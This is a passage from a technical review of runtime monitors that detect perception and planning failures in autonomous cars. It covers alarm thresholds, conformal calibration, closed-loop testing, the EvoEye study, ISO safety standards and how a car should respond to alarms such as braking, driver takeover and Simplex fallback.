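The choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion about whether a monitor needs internal access. On a failure measure that combined path error with collisions, activations scored 0.844. This was higher than the score for the car's motion and route command (0.753) or the planned path and route command (0.815), but lower than the score for motion, planned path and route command together (0.900). Testing activations against only one of the weaker combinations would have led to the conclusion that internal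 access was necessary.

The audit covers two networks and small monitors, and a more elaborate monitor might extract more from the activations. The tests of VAD were also open-loop. More importantly for detection, the LaneSegNet measure ignored lanes that the network missed entirely. When a detector misses a pedestrian, the output may hold no trace of that pedestrian, while the activations may still contain a weak response. The audit therefore doesn't show that TRIM's activations are useless. But TRIM has not been put through the same test, because the only output-based alarms in its evaluation used the highest confidence score. Engineers considering an activation monitor should first build the best output monitor they can, then measure how much the activations improve on it on the same frames.

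### Physical plausibility

Simple rules can catch some impossible outputs. If a pedestrian's box moves three metres between frames 0.1 seconds apart, the pedestrian would have to be running at 30 metres per second, so at least one of the boxes is wrong or the tracker has mistaken two people for one.

A more detailed check predicts what a sensor should have measured if the network's output were correct. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier, 2026) applies this check to a network that estimates a vehicle's position, size and heading from radar data. A physical model uses these estimates to calculate which sides of the vehicle face the radar, how strongly they should reflect, and what pattern of speeds the turning wheels should produce. The check then compares the expected radar points with the measured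 ones.

The module scores the match with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that one set of points has to move to match the other. If the model expects reflections 1, 2 and 3 metres along the side of a car and the radar measures them at 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 metres, the distance is 0.5 metres. Engert and colleagues apply the same idea to the number of reflections and their strength. If the match is poor, the module can rotate the estimated vehicle to find a heading that fits better.

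On 1,192 real radar frames, this improved heading accuracy by about 19%. The car uses heading to predict where the other vehicle will go, and an error of 10 degrees puts the predicted position 2.6 metres to one side after 15 metres of travel. The 19% figure measures how well the module corrects headings, not how many wrong boxes it would flag if it were used as an alarm. Like any check that starts from a detected object, the module can't catch a vehicle that the network missed.

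### Agreement over time and between sensors

Real objects don't vanish and reappear. If a detector reports a pedestrian at 20 metres, then 19, then nothing, then 17, a monitor can infer that the detector missed the pedestrian in the third frame. Monitors can also check for sudden changes in an object's size or position, or in its class, as in the Tempe crash.

This works best for brief errors. If the detector never finds a pedestrian, its outputs show an empty road throughout, with no inconsistency for the monitor to detect. A pedestrian who walks behind a van produces the same gap as a missed detection, so the monitor also needs data on which areas are hidden from view.

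Disagreement between sensors or between software modules can expose errors that last longer. Suppose a camera, a lidar and a radar each report whether a vehicle is ahead, and the monitor accepts the majority report. If each sensor is wrong in 5% of frames and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in about 0.7% of frames. But if a reflection in a shop window causes the same error in both the camera and the lidar, the monitor will reject the radar's correct report. In their review of monitoring methods, Yatbaz and colleagues note that consistency checks depend on having enough correct decisions to expose the wrong ones, which is not always the case.

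Cars that exchange data by radio can also check one another. *Beyond Line of Sight* (2026) distinguishes reports that contradict themselves from reports that contradict those of other cars, as when one car reports a patch of road as empty and another reports a pedestrian there. The comparison has to allow for errors in each car's estimate of its position, since a car that misjudges its own location will put the pedestrian in the wrong place. The method assesses reliability separately for each small area of the road, so a car could slow down for a doubtful area on its own path and ignore one on a side street.

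### Comparing a plan with its stated reason

Some driving models write a short explanation with each planned path, such as "change lane to the left because the traffic ahead is slow". A monitor can therefore also compare the path with its explanation. In *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026), the monitor uses a language model to judge whether the path carries out the stated manoeuvre.

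The language model needs information about the shape of the road. In one case, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 driving model output a written plan to move slightly left to avoid a rubbish bin. The road bent to the right, so the car's path ended 6.6 metres to the right of where it had been pointing, even though it moved from 0.96 metres right of the lane centre to 0.54 metres left of it. A monitor that received only the coordinates wrongly flagged a contradiction between the plan and the path. Adding the car's position within the lane, taken from a detailed map, removed many such false alarms.

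Yu and colleagues collected 150 plans with explanations from a simulator and judged them by hand. A third of the explanations were unreliable, mostly because they mentioned something that was not there. Of the 100 plans with reliable explanations, 26 did not match their explanations, and nine were unsafe. The best version of the monitor, which used Claude Opus 5.5, flagged seven of the nine unsafe plans and 18 of the 91 safe ones. The two unsafe plans it missed matched their explanations, so even a perfect consistency check would not have caught them. SelfOracle, the image monitor, flagged at most three of the nine unsafe plans.

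The main test had only nine unsafe plans, so each one changes recall by 11 percentage points. On a separate set of 15 unsafe plans from hazardous scenes, the same version flagged seven. Before the main test, Yu and colleagues removed unreliable explanations by hand, along with their plans, which included eight of the 17 unsafe ones. A car would need to recognise bad explanations automatically. It is also uncertain whether the method is fast enough, because Alpamayo 1.5 produces ten plans per second in this setup and the service that ran Claude Opus 5.5 did not report the delay for each query.

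### Asking a vision-language model about the scene

A vision-language model takes in images and text and answers in words. It can apply general knowledge to scenes that a detector's designers did not anticipate, such as a truck carrying traffic lights. Engineers can show it images of the road ahead and ask whether anything is unusual, but it is difficult to get a reliable answer in time.

Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, used NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason1-7B to label short video clips "Normal" or "Anomaly". The unoptimised model took about 25 seconds per frame on a powerful desktop graphics card. Faster software and limits on answer length cut the time per check to about half a second. They tested the model on practice videos for the British driving theory test, using five frames from each five-second window. It caught 77% of the hazards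 but also flagged 47% of the normal windows, and 62% of its alarms were false.

The half-second delay doesn't include the wait for new video. In this test a new window began every two seconds, so the monitor could take about 2.5 seconds to respond to a hazard that appeared just after one window ended. A car at 30 metres per second covers 75 metres in that time. More frequent checks would reduce the wait but need more computing power.

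Shrinking the model by storing its numbers in a 4-bit format saved only about 0.05 seconds per check and cut recall on video from 77% to 11%. The same format had worked as well as a larger one on still photographs of road damage, so a test on photographs would not have revealed the problem. Runwal and colleagues set targets of 90% recall and 80% precision, the share of alarms that are correct. They count the precision target as met, but the 83% they cite comes from the photographs, where recall was only 47%. On video, precision was 38%. They say that the model must not be a car's only safety layer.

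Road works pose a different timing problem. In *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026), the system started its advisory an average of 2.7 seconds too early or too late (median 1.3). It detected 43% of the changes between stages of a work zone within a second of their labeled times, but only 19% of the changes it reported were correct by that standard. Some of this error comes from the labels, because people disagree about where a work zone begins.

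Asking whether a scene is unusual still leaves open whether the car is handling it well. Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, therefore ask about the right action. Their monitor works in two stages:

1. A vision-language model watches 2.5 seconds of video that stop before the outcome, and decides whether the car should continue, slow down, stop or wait.
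2. Software describes the car's actual motion in words, and the model checks whether this fits the expected action. A mismatch triggers the alarm.

Driving past a stop sign printed on a billboard is then normal, and braking hard for it is an anomaly. On 235 video clips, the monitor caught 77% of the wrong actions and flagged 12% of the correct ones. A version that judged the whole video in one step caught 54% and flagged 7%. All the clips came from a video generator, and Adejumo and colleagues chose part of the prompt by trying more than 30 wordings on the same clips. Results on real roads could therefore be worse.

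The monitor also performs well below its average on one kind of failure. In a closely related run, it caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a picture, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, such as a fire hose across the road. The typical check in that run took 47 seconds on a data-centre chip. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers about 700 metres in that time, so the method is currently better suited to reviewing recorded trips than to stopping a moving car.

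## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the monitor

The results for TRIM, the missed-object monitor for lidar, depend heavily on the alarm threshold. The CenterPoint detector missed at least one object in 918 of the 6,019 test frames. Yatbaz and colleagues report the false-alarm rate at several levels of recall, and the other columns can be calculated from these figures.

| Recall | Failures caught | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
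|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 459 | 23.9% | 1,220 | 27% |
| 80% | 734 | 50.2% | 2,560 | 22% |
| 90% | 826 | 64.2% | 3,270 | 20% |
| 95% | 872 | 75.9% | 3,870 | 18% |
| 99% | 909 | At least 91.9% | At least 4,690 | At most 16% |

Since 15% of the frames contain a failure, an alarm that sounded at random would be right 15% of the time. At 95% recall, TRIM's alarm is barely better, at 18%. The absence of an alarm is more informative. At that setting, TRIM raises no alarm on about 1,275 frames, a fifth of the total, and only 46 of them (3.6%) contain a failure. The score could therefore help a car identify the frames in which the detector is least likely to fail.

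### Weighing misses against false alarms

As recall gets closer to 100%, each extra failure caught brings more false alarms. Going from 50% to 80% recall adds about five false alarms per extra failure caught, going from 90% to 95% adds 13, and going from 95% to 99% adds at least 22.

Yatbaz and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold according to the relative cost of missed failures and false alarms. Let H again be the average harm avoided by catching a failure, C the average cost of a false alarm and p the share of frames with a failure. Lowering the threshold a little raises recall by Δr and the false-alarm rate by Δa. The change is worthwhile as long as

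p · Δr · H > (1 − p) · Δa · C.

If H is ten times C, engineers should stop at roughly 90% recall, because the next increase in recall adds 13 false alarms for each additional failure caught. At 90% recall, TRIM would flag about two thirds of all frames. No car could brake that often, so C can be this low only if the car's response to an alarm is very mild. Yatbaz and colleagues accordingly describe TRIM as a supporting signal to combine with other evidence rather than a standalone alarm.

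The table also somewhat overstates the monitor's performance, because Yatbaz and colleagues found the threshold for each level of recall using the test frames, whereas engineers building a car have to fix it beforehand. When Yatbaz and colleagues trained the monitor three times from different random starting points and used a threshold of 0.5 each time, recall averaged 66%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, but AUROC hardly varied. A retrained monitor can therefore rank frames as well as the old one and still behave differently at the same threshold, so engineers need to set the threshold again after each retraining.

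### From frames to hours of driving

A monitor that checks 10 frames a second checks 36,000 frames an hour. A false-alarm rate of 1% per frame means 360 false alarms an hour, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 means 3.6. At the lower rate, a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis that each drove ten hours a day would have 36,000 false alarms a day. To limit each car to one false alarm per 100 hours, the rate would have to be 1 in 3.6 million frames.

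Dangerous failures are also much rarer than the 15% in TRIM's test set, which counts any missed road user in a wide corridor ahead as a failure. If a dangerous failure affects 1 frame in 100,000, a monitor with 95% recall and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would catch nine or ten of the 10 failures in a million frames and raise about 100 false alarms. Only about 9% of its alarms would be correct, even though its false-alarm rate is more than 2,000 times lower than TRIM's at 50% recall.

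These figures count every flagged frame separately, although passengers would notice a run of flagged frames as one incident. An average of 3.6 false alarms an hour could mean one burst of 36 flagged frames every ten hours, which the car might handle with one brief slowdown. Test reports should therefore give the number of incidents per hour and their length, as well as the rate per frame. Stocco and colleagues partly did this for the SelfOracle image monitor. They did not count false alarms that directly followed another false alarm, because the car would already be responding. This means their false-alarm rates are not directly comparable with TRIM's.

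### Waiting for several alarms in a row

Engineers often try to reduce false alarms by making the car respond only after several consecutive alarms. This helps less than it would if the monitor's errors were independent, because neighbouring frames show almost the same scene, so whatever caused one false alarm usually causes the next. If errors were independent and the false-alarm rate were 5% per frame, the chance of false alarms on three given consecutive frames would be only 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000.

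In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) tested this rule on a monitor that predicts collisions in a driving simulator. They chose thresholds meant to give false-alarm rates of 5% and 1% per frame. The table shows the number of runs with an alarm, calculated from their published precision and recall.

| Situation and intended rate | Collision runs, one alarm | Collision runs, three in a row | Safe runs, one alarm | Safe runs, three in a row |
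|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, 5% | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 42 of 50 | 39 of 50 |
| Motorway, 1% | 21 of 25 | 16 of 25 | 30 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| Intersection, 5% | 98 of 99 | 91 of 99 | 26 of 33 | 18 of 33 |
| Intersection, 1% | 64 of 99 | 55 of 99 | 4 of 33 | 2 of 33 |

On the motorway at the 5% setting, the rule removed the alarm from only three of the 42 safe runs that had raised one. The actual false-alarm rate there was about 7%, and runs averaged 434 frames. If the errors had been independent, only six or seven of the 50 safe runs would have contained three false alarms in a row. In the other three rows, the rule cleared a larger share of the safe runs that had raised an alarm, but it also missed five to nine more collisions.

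This monitor works at 20 frames a second, so three frames span a tenth of a second. Frames further apart would be less alike, but waiting for them would delay the alarm. Confirmation from a different type of sensor can come at once, and the two sensors are less likely to share an error.

### Conformal calibration

Engineers can also choose a threshold in a way that guarantees a limit on false alarms. The method, conformal calibration, sets the threshold from the ranking of past scores and does not require them to follow any particular curve, such as SelfOracle's gamma distribution. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses a version of it for a two-armed robot. For a car, it could work as follows:

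1. Engineers collect n normal drives that they did not use to train the monitor, and note the highest score in each.
2. They choose α, the share of normal drives in which they will accept a false alarm.
3. They sort the n scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. On later drives, the alarm sounds when a score exceeds that threshold.

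With 99 drives and α at 5%, the threshold is the 95th score, counting from the lowest. If the next normal drive is similar to the 99, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Five of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

The guarantee applies to whole drives, so it holds even though neighbouring frames within a drive are alike. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a threshold that varies during a run, and it also limits the share of successful runs with a false alarm. Strict limits need a lot of data. To guarantee that no more than 1 normal drive in 10,000 has a false alarm, engineers need at least 9,999 normal drives.

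The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 99 drives engineers might have collected. With one particular set, the true rate could easily be 3% or 8%. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a stricter guarantee that holds for the particular set, except with a small probability, which the engineers choose in advance.

A limit on false alarms does not ensure that the monitor catches any failures, because even a monitor that produced random scores could meet it. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) instead limits the share of failures that get no timely alert. This requires calibrating on recorded failures, and the study used 50 unsafe runs at a time. By the same ranking argument, 50 runs cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1 in 51, or about 2%. Simulated flights can easily supply such failures, but a good driving system produces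 few on real roads.

### When the guarantee fails

Conformal calibration assumes that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their statistical pattern. Drives chosen at random from the same month in the same city roughly meet this condition. If engineers calibrate in summer and the car drives in snow, the new scores follow a different pattern and the guarantee no longer applies.

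Unusual inputs are a main reason for having a monitor, but they can break either kind of guarantee. If the car handles snow well but snowy images are unusual, false alarms can exceed the promised limit. SelfOracle's threshold was not conformal, but it had this problem in the simulator, where a setting meant to produce 5% false alarms produced 11.9% in altered weather. Exceeding the limit on missed failures is more dangerous. If a new type of vehicle causes failures with low scores, the monitor may miss far more of them than the guarantee allows, with no sign that anything is wrong.

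The assumption can also fail on familiar roads:

- A change in how the car drives changes its later scores, as *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* points out for control policies in general. A software update could do this, and so could connecting the alarm to the brakes.
- Engineers may calibrate on single frames as if they were separate examples. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) shows that overlapping observations make a monitor's scores depend on one another. TRIM reads four frames at a time, so two successive scores share three of them. Its 5,623 validation frames also come from only 140 scenes, which makes the useful sample much smaller than it looks.

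Researchers can easily meet the assumption in a test. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) calibrated a monitor on 1,066 recorded traffic scenes from Waymo and tested it on 567 others. The limits the monitor calculated held at least 90% of the time, as intended. The monitor certified a lane change as safe in 77% of time steps, and none of those certifications was wrong. But both sets were random samples from the same collection, so the test confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how well the monitor would work in a new city.

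*The Premise Is the Problem* lists methods that tolerate limited changes or adjust to them as they happen. Methods that adjust need feedback on their errors, but a car that misses a pedestrian on a side street may never receive any. Engineers can calibrate separately for each city and season, and treat the guarantee as void whenever the car encounters conditions that the calibration data doesn't cover.

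### Why recorded drives are not enough

The figures for TRIM all come from recordings, so they show whether an alarm would have sounded but not what would have happened next. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm two seconds before a recorded collision. If the car had braked, its position, its camera images and the traffic around it would have differed from those in the recording. The recording also can't show whether a needless stop would have caused the vehicle behind to hit the car.

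Recordings of real driving also contain few crashes. Stocco and colleagues used a simulator partly because the public driving images they considered included no crashes or road departures. They scored SelfOracle on recordings of the simulated drives and left connecting it to a response for future work. Its 77% recall therefore means that alarms preceded 77% of the crashes and road departures, but the test didn't show whether the monitor could have prevented them.

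A closed-loop test can measure how often the monitor prevents failures. Engineers run each simulated situation twice from the same starting point, once with the alarm disconnected and once with the alarm triggering the car's response. The table shows made-up results for 1,000 pairs of runs.

| | Collision with alarm connected | No collision with alarm connected |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with alarm disconnected | 20 | 40 |
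| No collision with alarm disconnected | 10 | 930 |

Here the alarm prevented 40 of 60 collisions and caused 10 new ones, for a net reduction of 30. Engineers would also count the needless stops in the 930 runs that were safe both with and without the alarm.

A third set of runs, with alarms triggered at random but as often as the monitor's, would show how much of the gain comes from timing. A car that often slows down, for whatever reason, will avoid some collisions. If random alarms prevented 35 of the 60 collisions, little of the gain would come from the monitor's timing.

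A closed-loop test, like the ARGUS test described earlier, measures the monitor and the response together. If the result is poor, engineers need the monitor's own recall and warning time to tell which part to improve.

### EvoEye

Cheng and colleagues released EvoEye in July 2026. It monitors a whole modular driving system instead of one network, and looks for developing collisions instead of perception errors. They tested it on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in the CARLA simulator. Apollo processed the simulated sensor data itself, so the test included its perception errors.

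The monitor works as follows:

1. Twenty times a second, it reads the messages that Apollo's modules put out: the detected road users, their predicted paths, Apollo's own planned path, and the control commands.
2. Small networks turn each message into a list of numbers, and another network combines the lists from the latest five frames.
3. The output is a score from 0 to 1 for the risk of a collision within the next three seconds.

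This takes about 2.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, compared with the 50 to 100 milliseconds between Apollo's control decisions.

Cheng and colleagues tested two situations. On a motorway, six other vehicles cut in, overtook or braked suddenly. At an intersection, five vehicles turned or crossed in front of the car. Software chose the speeds, positions and timing at random. Each situation ran for 12 hours, and the monitor was trained on the first six hours.

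They compared EvoEye with three other monitors. Time to collision divides the gap to another vehicle by the speed at which the gap is closing. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules for safe distances. The third is an autoencoder modelled on SelfOracle, but it takes Apollo's messages as input instead of camera images. The table gives the results per frame at an intended false-alarm rate of 5%.

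| Monitor | Motorway: recall | Motorway: alarms that are right | Intersection: recall | Intersection: alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0% | 0% | 35.0% | 51.3% |
| RSS | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 40.5% |
| Autoencoder | 11.1% | 5.7% | 23.4% | 32.6% |
| EvoEye before retraining | 48.9% | 21.7% | 64.8% | 71.1% |

EvoEye's recall was higher than the best alternative's by 37.8 percentage points on the motorway and 29.8 at the intersection. These are large gains, although two of the alternatives caught nothing on the motorway. A version of EvoEye that read only the list of detected road users is a harder comparison. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, was 28.3 on the motorway and 62.0 at the intersection. The full version scored 30.1 and 67.8, so the messages from the other modules helped, but most of the performance came from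 that list, which has no entry for a vehicle that Apollo misses.

The base rate explains much of the difference between the two situations. Only 3.8% of the motorway frames came within three seconds of a collision, compared with 15.3% at the intersection. With the intersection's base rate, about 56% of the motorway monitor's alarms would have been correct, instead of 22%. Both base rates are far higher than in real traffic, because a third of the motorway runs and three quarters of the intersection runs ended in a collision.

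### EvoEye's warning times

The median warning came 4.2 seconds before the collision on the motorway and 2.8 seconds before it at the intersection. At the intersection, the time-to-collision metric gave only 1.1 seconds of warning. The autoencoder gave 3.7 seconds but missed 17 of the 99 collisions.

The motorway figure is weaker evidence than the intersection figure. Cheng and colleagues count a frame as unsafe only in the last three seconds before a collision. The motorway median of 4.2 seconds means that in at least half of the collisions, the earliest warning came in a frame they had labelled safe. The monitor also raised an alarm in 42 of the 50 runs without a collision, so some of these early warnings may have been false alarms that happened to come before a crash. Cheng and colleagues make the same criticism of RSS, which flagged three collision runs without raising an alarm in the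 last three seconds. At the intersection, the typical warning came within the last three seconds.

### Retraining the monitor on its mistakes

EvoEye can also search for situations that its monitor scores badly. For each simulated run, it averages the difference between the monitor's score and the correct score, which is 1 in the last three seconds before a collision and 0 otherwise. It then picks an earlier run at random. If the monitor scored similar runs badly or inconsistently, EvoEye usually creates another run like them. Otherwise, it usually tries something new. After every 20 runs, EvoEye retrains the monitor on all the data collected so far.

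Cheng and colleagues compared this with other ways of using six more hours of simulation. The tool AVFuzzer searches for collisions, whether or not the monitor already predicts them.

| Extra training data | Motorway recall | Intersection recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% | 64.8% |
| Random runs | 42.6% | 69.5% |
| Runs found by AVFuzzer | 39.9% | 65.8% |
| Runs the monitor judged badly | 56.4% | 75.0% |

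The gains are probably real but smaller than they look in the table. On the motorway, more random data lowered recall by 6 points, so chance differences between training runs may be nearly as large as the 7.5-point gain. At the intersection, the false-alarm rate rose from about 5% to about 6%, which accounts for part of the extra recall. AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, still improved from 0.774 to 0.800 on the motorway and from 0.918 to 0.943 at the intersection.

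The retrained monitor also caught 31% of the unsafe frames that the original had missed on the motorway and 48% at the intersection, compared with 13.5% and 39% after training on random runs. The same retraining barely helped the autoencoder, which learns only from normal driving.

The test covered one driving system, one simulator and two situations, and its runs came from the same range of speeds and positions as the training runs. The training runs included no pedestrians, cyclists or closed lanes. Apollo never responded to an alarm, so the experiment does not show that EvoEye would have prevented any of the collisions.

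### What the safety standards require

Two international standards guide an assessor judging such evidence. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers danger from a system that has no fault but is not good enough for the situation, such as a detector that misses a pedestrian in fog. The ISO 26262 series covers faults such as a broken circuit.

Under ISO 21448, developers identify the hazards, set limits for the remaining risk and look for "triggering conditions", the circumstances that expose a weakness. They test the system in known dangerous situations and estimate the risk from unknown ones. After release, they monitor incidents on the road.

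ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends this work to AI. It covers both AI that drives and AI that serves as a safety mechanism, so a learned monitor needs its own safety evidence. It sets no detailed performance requirements because uses of AI vary widely and the technology changes quickly. Instead, developers have to build a safety argument for each project, and the assessor judges whether the evidence supports it. The table applies the two standards' main points to a monitor.

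| What the standards call for | What an assessor could look for in a monitor |
|---|---|
| Limits on the remaining risk | A maximum number of missed failures and false alarms per hour, with reasons |
| Analysis of triggering conditions | Separate results for fog, glare, night and other known problems |
| Evidence about unknown situations | Tests in places and conditions that played no part in setting the threshold |
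| Testing in the whole vehicle | Closed-loop tests with the alarm connected to the car's response |
| Data from operation | Records of false alarms and of failures without an alarm |
| New validation and approval after retraining | A new threshold and new tests for each version of the monitor |

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, shows how to derive such limits for a stop-sign detector. Hawkins starts with the acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, then considers how many signs the car will pass, how many camera frames will show each one and how far away the car must start braking. Under the resulting requirement, the detector must detect a sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.

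Hawkins also limits false detections, because a needless stop could cause a rear-end collision. The limit is ambiguously worded but seems to allow the car to detect a false sign in 1% of frames. At 10 frames a second, that would be up to 360 an hour, so the car would have to combine several frames or check a map before stopping. An assessor should therefore ask how the car decides whether to brake after a single frame is flagged.

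One work product in Hawkins' example gives the engineers responsible for the whole car a list of the AI system's known weaknesses and the conditions in which they appear. For TRIM, such a list would include the steep rise in false alarms above 90% recall. In Hawkins' example, each test must also have a pass or fail criterion, and people outside the development team prepare the final test data.

A new edition of ISO 21448 was at the working-draft stage in July 2026, and in February ISO had marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision.

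A safety case needs more than a good test record. Hodge and colleagues say that developers must also plan how to respond to each alert, including what the system will do immediately, how they will judge the alert's importance and how they will correct its cause.

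## Deciding what the car does after an alarm

An alarm can prevent a crash only if it leads to a change in the car's speed or path. The car can warn a human driver, slow down, switch to a simpler controller, ask a remote assistant for help, or stop. These responses take different amounts of time, and each depends on something that may also have failed.

### How much time a warning leaves

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle and the alarm sounds 2.8 seconds before impact, which was EvoEye's median warning time at the simulated intersection. The obstacle is 30 × 2.8 = 84 metres away. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop. That leaves 9 metres, which the car covers in 0.3 seconds, so it has to start braking within 0.3 seconds of the alarm to avoid a collision.

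If braking starts after a delay t, the speed at impact is √(v² − 2a(d − vt)), where v is the initial speed, a the braking rate and d the distance to the obstacle.

| Delay before braking | Distance left | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 75 m | The car just stops in time |
| 0.5 s | 69 m | 8.5 m/s |
| 1 s | 54 m | 15.9 m/s |
| 2 s | 24 m | 24.7 m/s |

To stop before hitting a stationary obstacle, a car needs an alarm at least t + v / (2a) before it would reach the obstacle at its current speed, where t is the delay before braking starts, v is the speed and a is the deceleration. With braking at 6 metres per second squared, the second term is 2.5 seconds at 30 metres per second and 1.25 seconds at 15, so with the same warning time the slower car can start braking 1.25 seconds later.

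| Response | Time it takes | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the driver | Often 2 to 6 seconds, sometimes more than 20 | The alert, and a driver who is able to respond |
| Slow down | Starts almost at once; losing 5 m/s at a gentle 2 m/s² takes 2.5 seconds | The brakes, and enough space behind the car |
| Switch to a simpler controller | A fraction of a second once the monitor has decided | Steering, brakes and the controller's own data about the road |
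| Ask a remote assistant | Depends on how many other cars are waiting | The mobile network, the car's cameras and a free assistant |
| Stop | 5 seconds from 30 m/s at 6 m/s² | The brakes, and a safe place to stop |

### Warning a human driver

*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, a 2019 analysis of 129 studies by Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and others, found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. The averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. In the example above, a driver who took 2.7 seconds would start braking 3 metres before the obstacle and hit it at 29 metres per second.

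Drivers take longer to take over when nothing seems urgent. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a motorway simulator to take control when there was no emergency. The typical time was about 4.5 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6 seconds for those who had been reading. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. These times were measured only until the driver took control, and a driver who has just looked up may need longer to understand the situation.

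A driver who needs 6 seconds to take over and then has to brake must be warned 8.5 seconds ahead, which is 255 metres at 30 metres per second. Few perception monitors can warn that early, because the detector may receive only a handful of lidar points from an object at that distance. A warning is more useful for problems the car can predict, such as the end of its operational design domain. If the approved stretch of motorway ends in one kilometre, the driver has 33 seconds at that speed.

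The driver of a level 2 car may react before any alert if they are paying attention. Otherwise they depend on the alert, which can come too late, as Tesla's visibility alerts did in some of the crashes NHTSA reviewed. A level 3 car must keep driving safely until the driver responds, and must have another action ready in case the driver never does.

### Slowing down

A car can brake gently while its monitor gathers more evidence. Suppose the car in the example waits one second for another sensor to confirm the obstacle. If it keeps its speed during that second and then brakes hard, it hits the obstacle at 15.9 metres per second. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared while it waits, the impact speed falls to 11.1 metres per second. If the alarm turns out to be false, the car has lost only 2 metres per second of speed.

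Gentle braking also limits the danger from behind. If a following driver copies the car's slowdown after a delay, the gap between the two vehicles shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by the delay. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, slowing by 5 metres per second shrinks the gap by 7.5 metres, while a full stop from 30 metres per second shrinks it by 45 metres. Engineers can therefore set a low alarm threshold for slight slowing and a much higher one for hard braking.

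Tesla drivers have reported many cases of phantom braking, in which the car slows needlessly. NHTSA opened an investigation in February 2022 covering 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 miles per hour at motorway speed within one to three seconds, with nothing ahead in their lane. Many reports described sunny roads with shadows. Losing 10 miles per hour over three seconds is mild braking, at about 1.5 metres per second squared, but losing 20 in one second would be close to an emergency stop.

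NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the summary that closed the case on 29 June, counts about 25,900 reported incidents after removing duplicates, and no crashes. The agency closed the case because it saw little evidence of danger. The cars had stayed in their lanes, and the gap to the vehicle behind had not shrunk enough to cause a collision. NHTSA adds that closing the case does not rule out a safety defect.

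Complaints to the agency fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released two software updates in early 2022 to reduce the braking, but complaints also rose and fell with news coverage, so we can't tell from them how well the updates worked. Some of the pattern in Tesla's data matched its removal of radar.

This record is reassuring about brief slowdowns in supervised cars, but it doesn't apply directly to robotaxis. Tesla drivers usually ended the braking by pressing the accelerator. In a robotaxi, the software that caused the braking would also have to detect that it was unnecessary.

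### Switching to a checked controller

A common design for switching controllers, called the Simplex architecture, pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler one that engineers have verified. Tsai and Hariri (2026) describe it in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*. In a car with a learned driving policy, it can work as follows:

1. The learned policy proposes an action.
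2. The monitor predicts where the car will be if it follows that action for one control cycle.
3. The monitor checks whether the fallback controller could still keep the car safe from there.
4. If it could, the car carries out the action. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over immediately.
5. The learned policy gets control back once its proposals have been safe for long enough.

Suppose the fallback controller responds within 0.2 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. A car travelling at 30 metres per second could cover 6 metres before braking starts and 75 metres while braking, so it needs 81 metres to stop. If the obstacle is 84 metres away and each cycle lasts 0.1 seconds, the monitor can accept one more proposal, which leaves 81 metres. It must reject the next one, because that would leave only 78.

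This design spares engineers from having to verify the learned policy. If the fallback controller can keep the car safe at the start, and the monitor accepts only actions that preserve this ability, the car remains safe whatever the policy outputs. But this holds only if the data is accurate. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, a car that switches at 81 metres still hits the obstacle at about 17 metres per second. If the detector misses the obstacle, it won't trigger a switch.

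ARGUS, the monitor for end-to-end systems described earlier, uses a fallback controller that can steer around obstacles as well as brake. The controller takes over when about four of the latest five checks predict a collision or a missed stop signal, or when the car has been stuck for too long. The learned policy regains control after 20 checks in a row without a hazard. Wang and colleagues ran most of their simulator tests on 220 short routes. The table shows the share of routes that each driving network completed in time and without a violation.

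| Driving network | Alone | With ARGUS | With ARGUS and exact data about the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 14.6% | 32.7% | 38.6% |
| UniAD | 14.1% | 39.6% | 52.3% |
| VAD | 17.3% | 39.1% | 44.6% |

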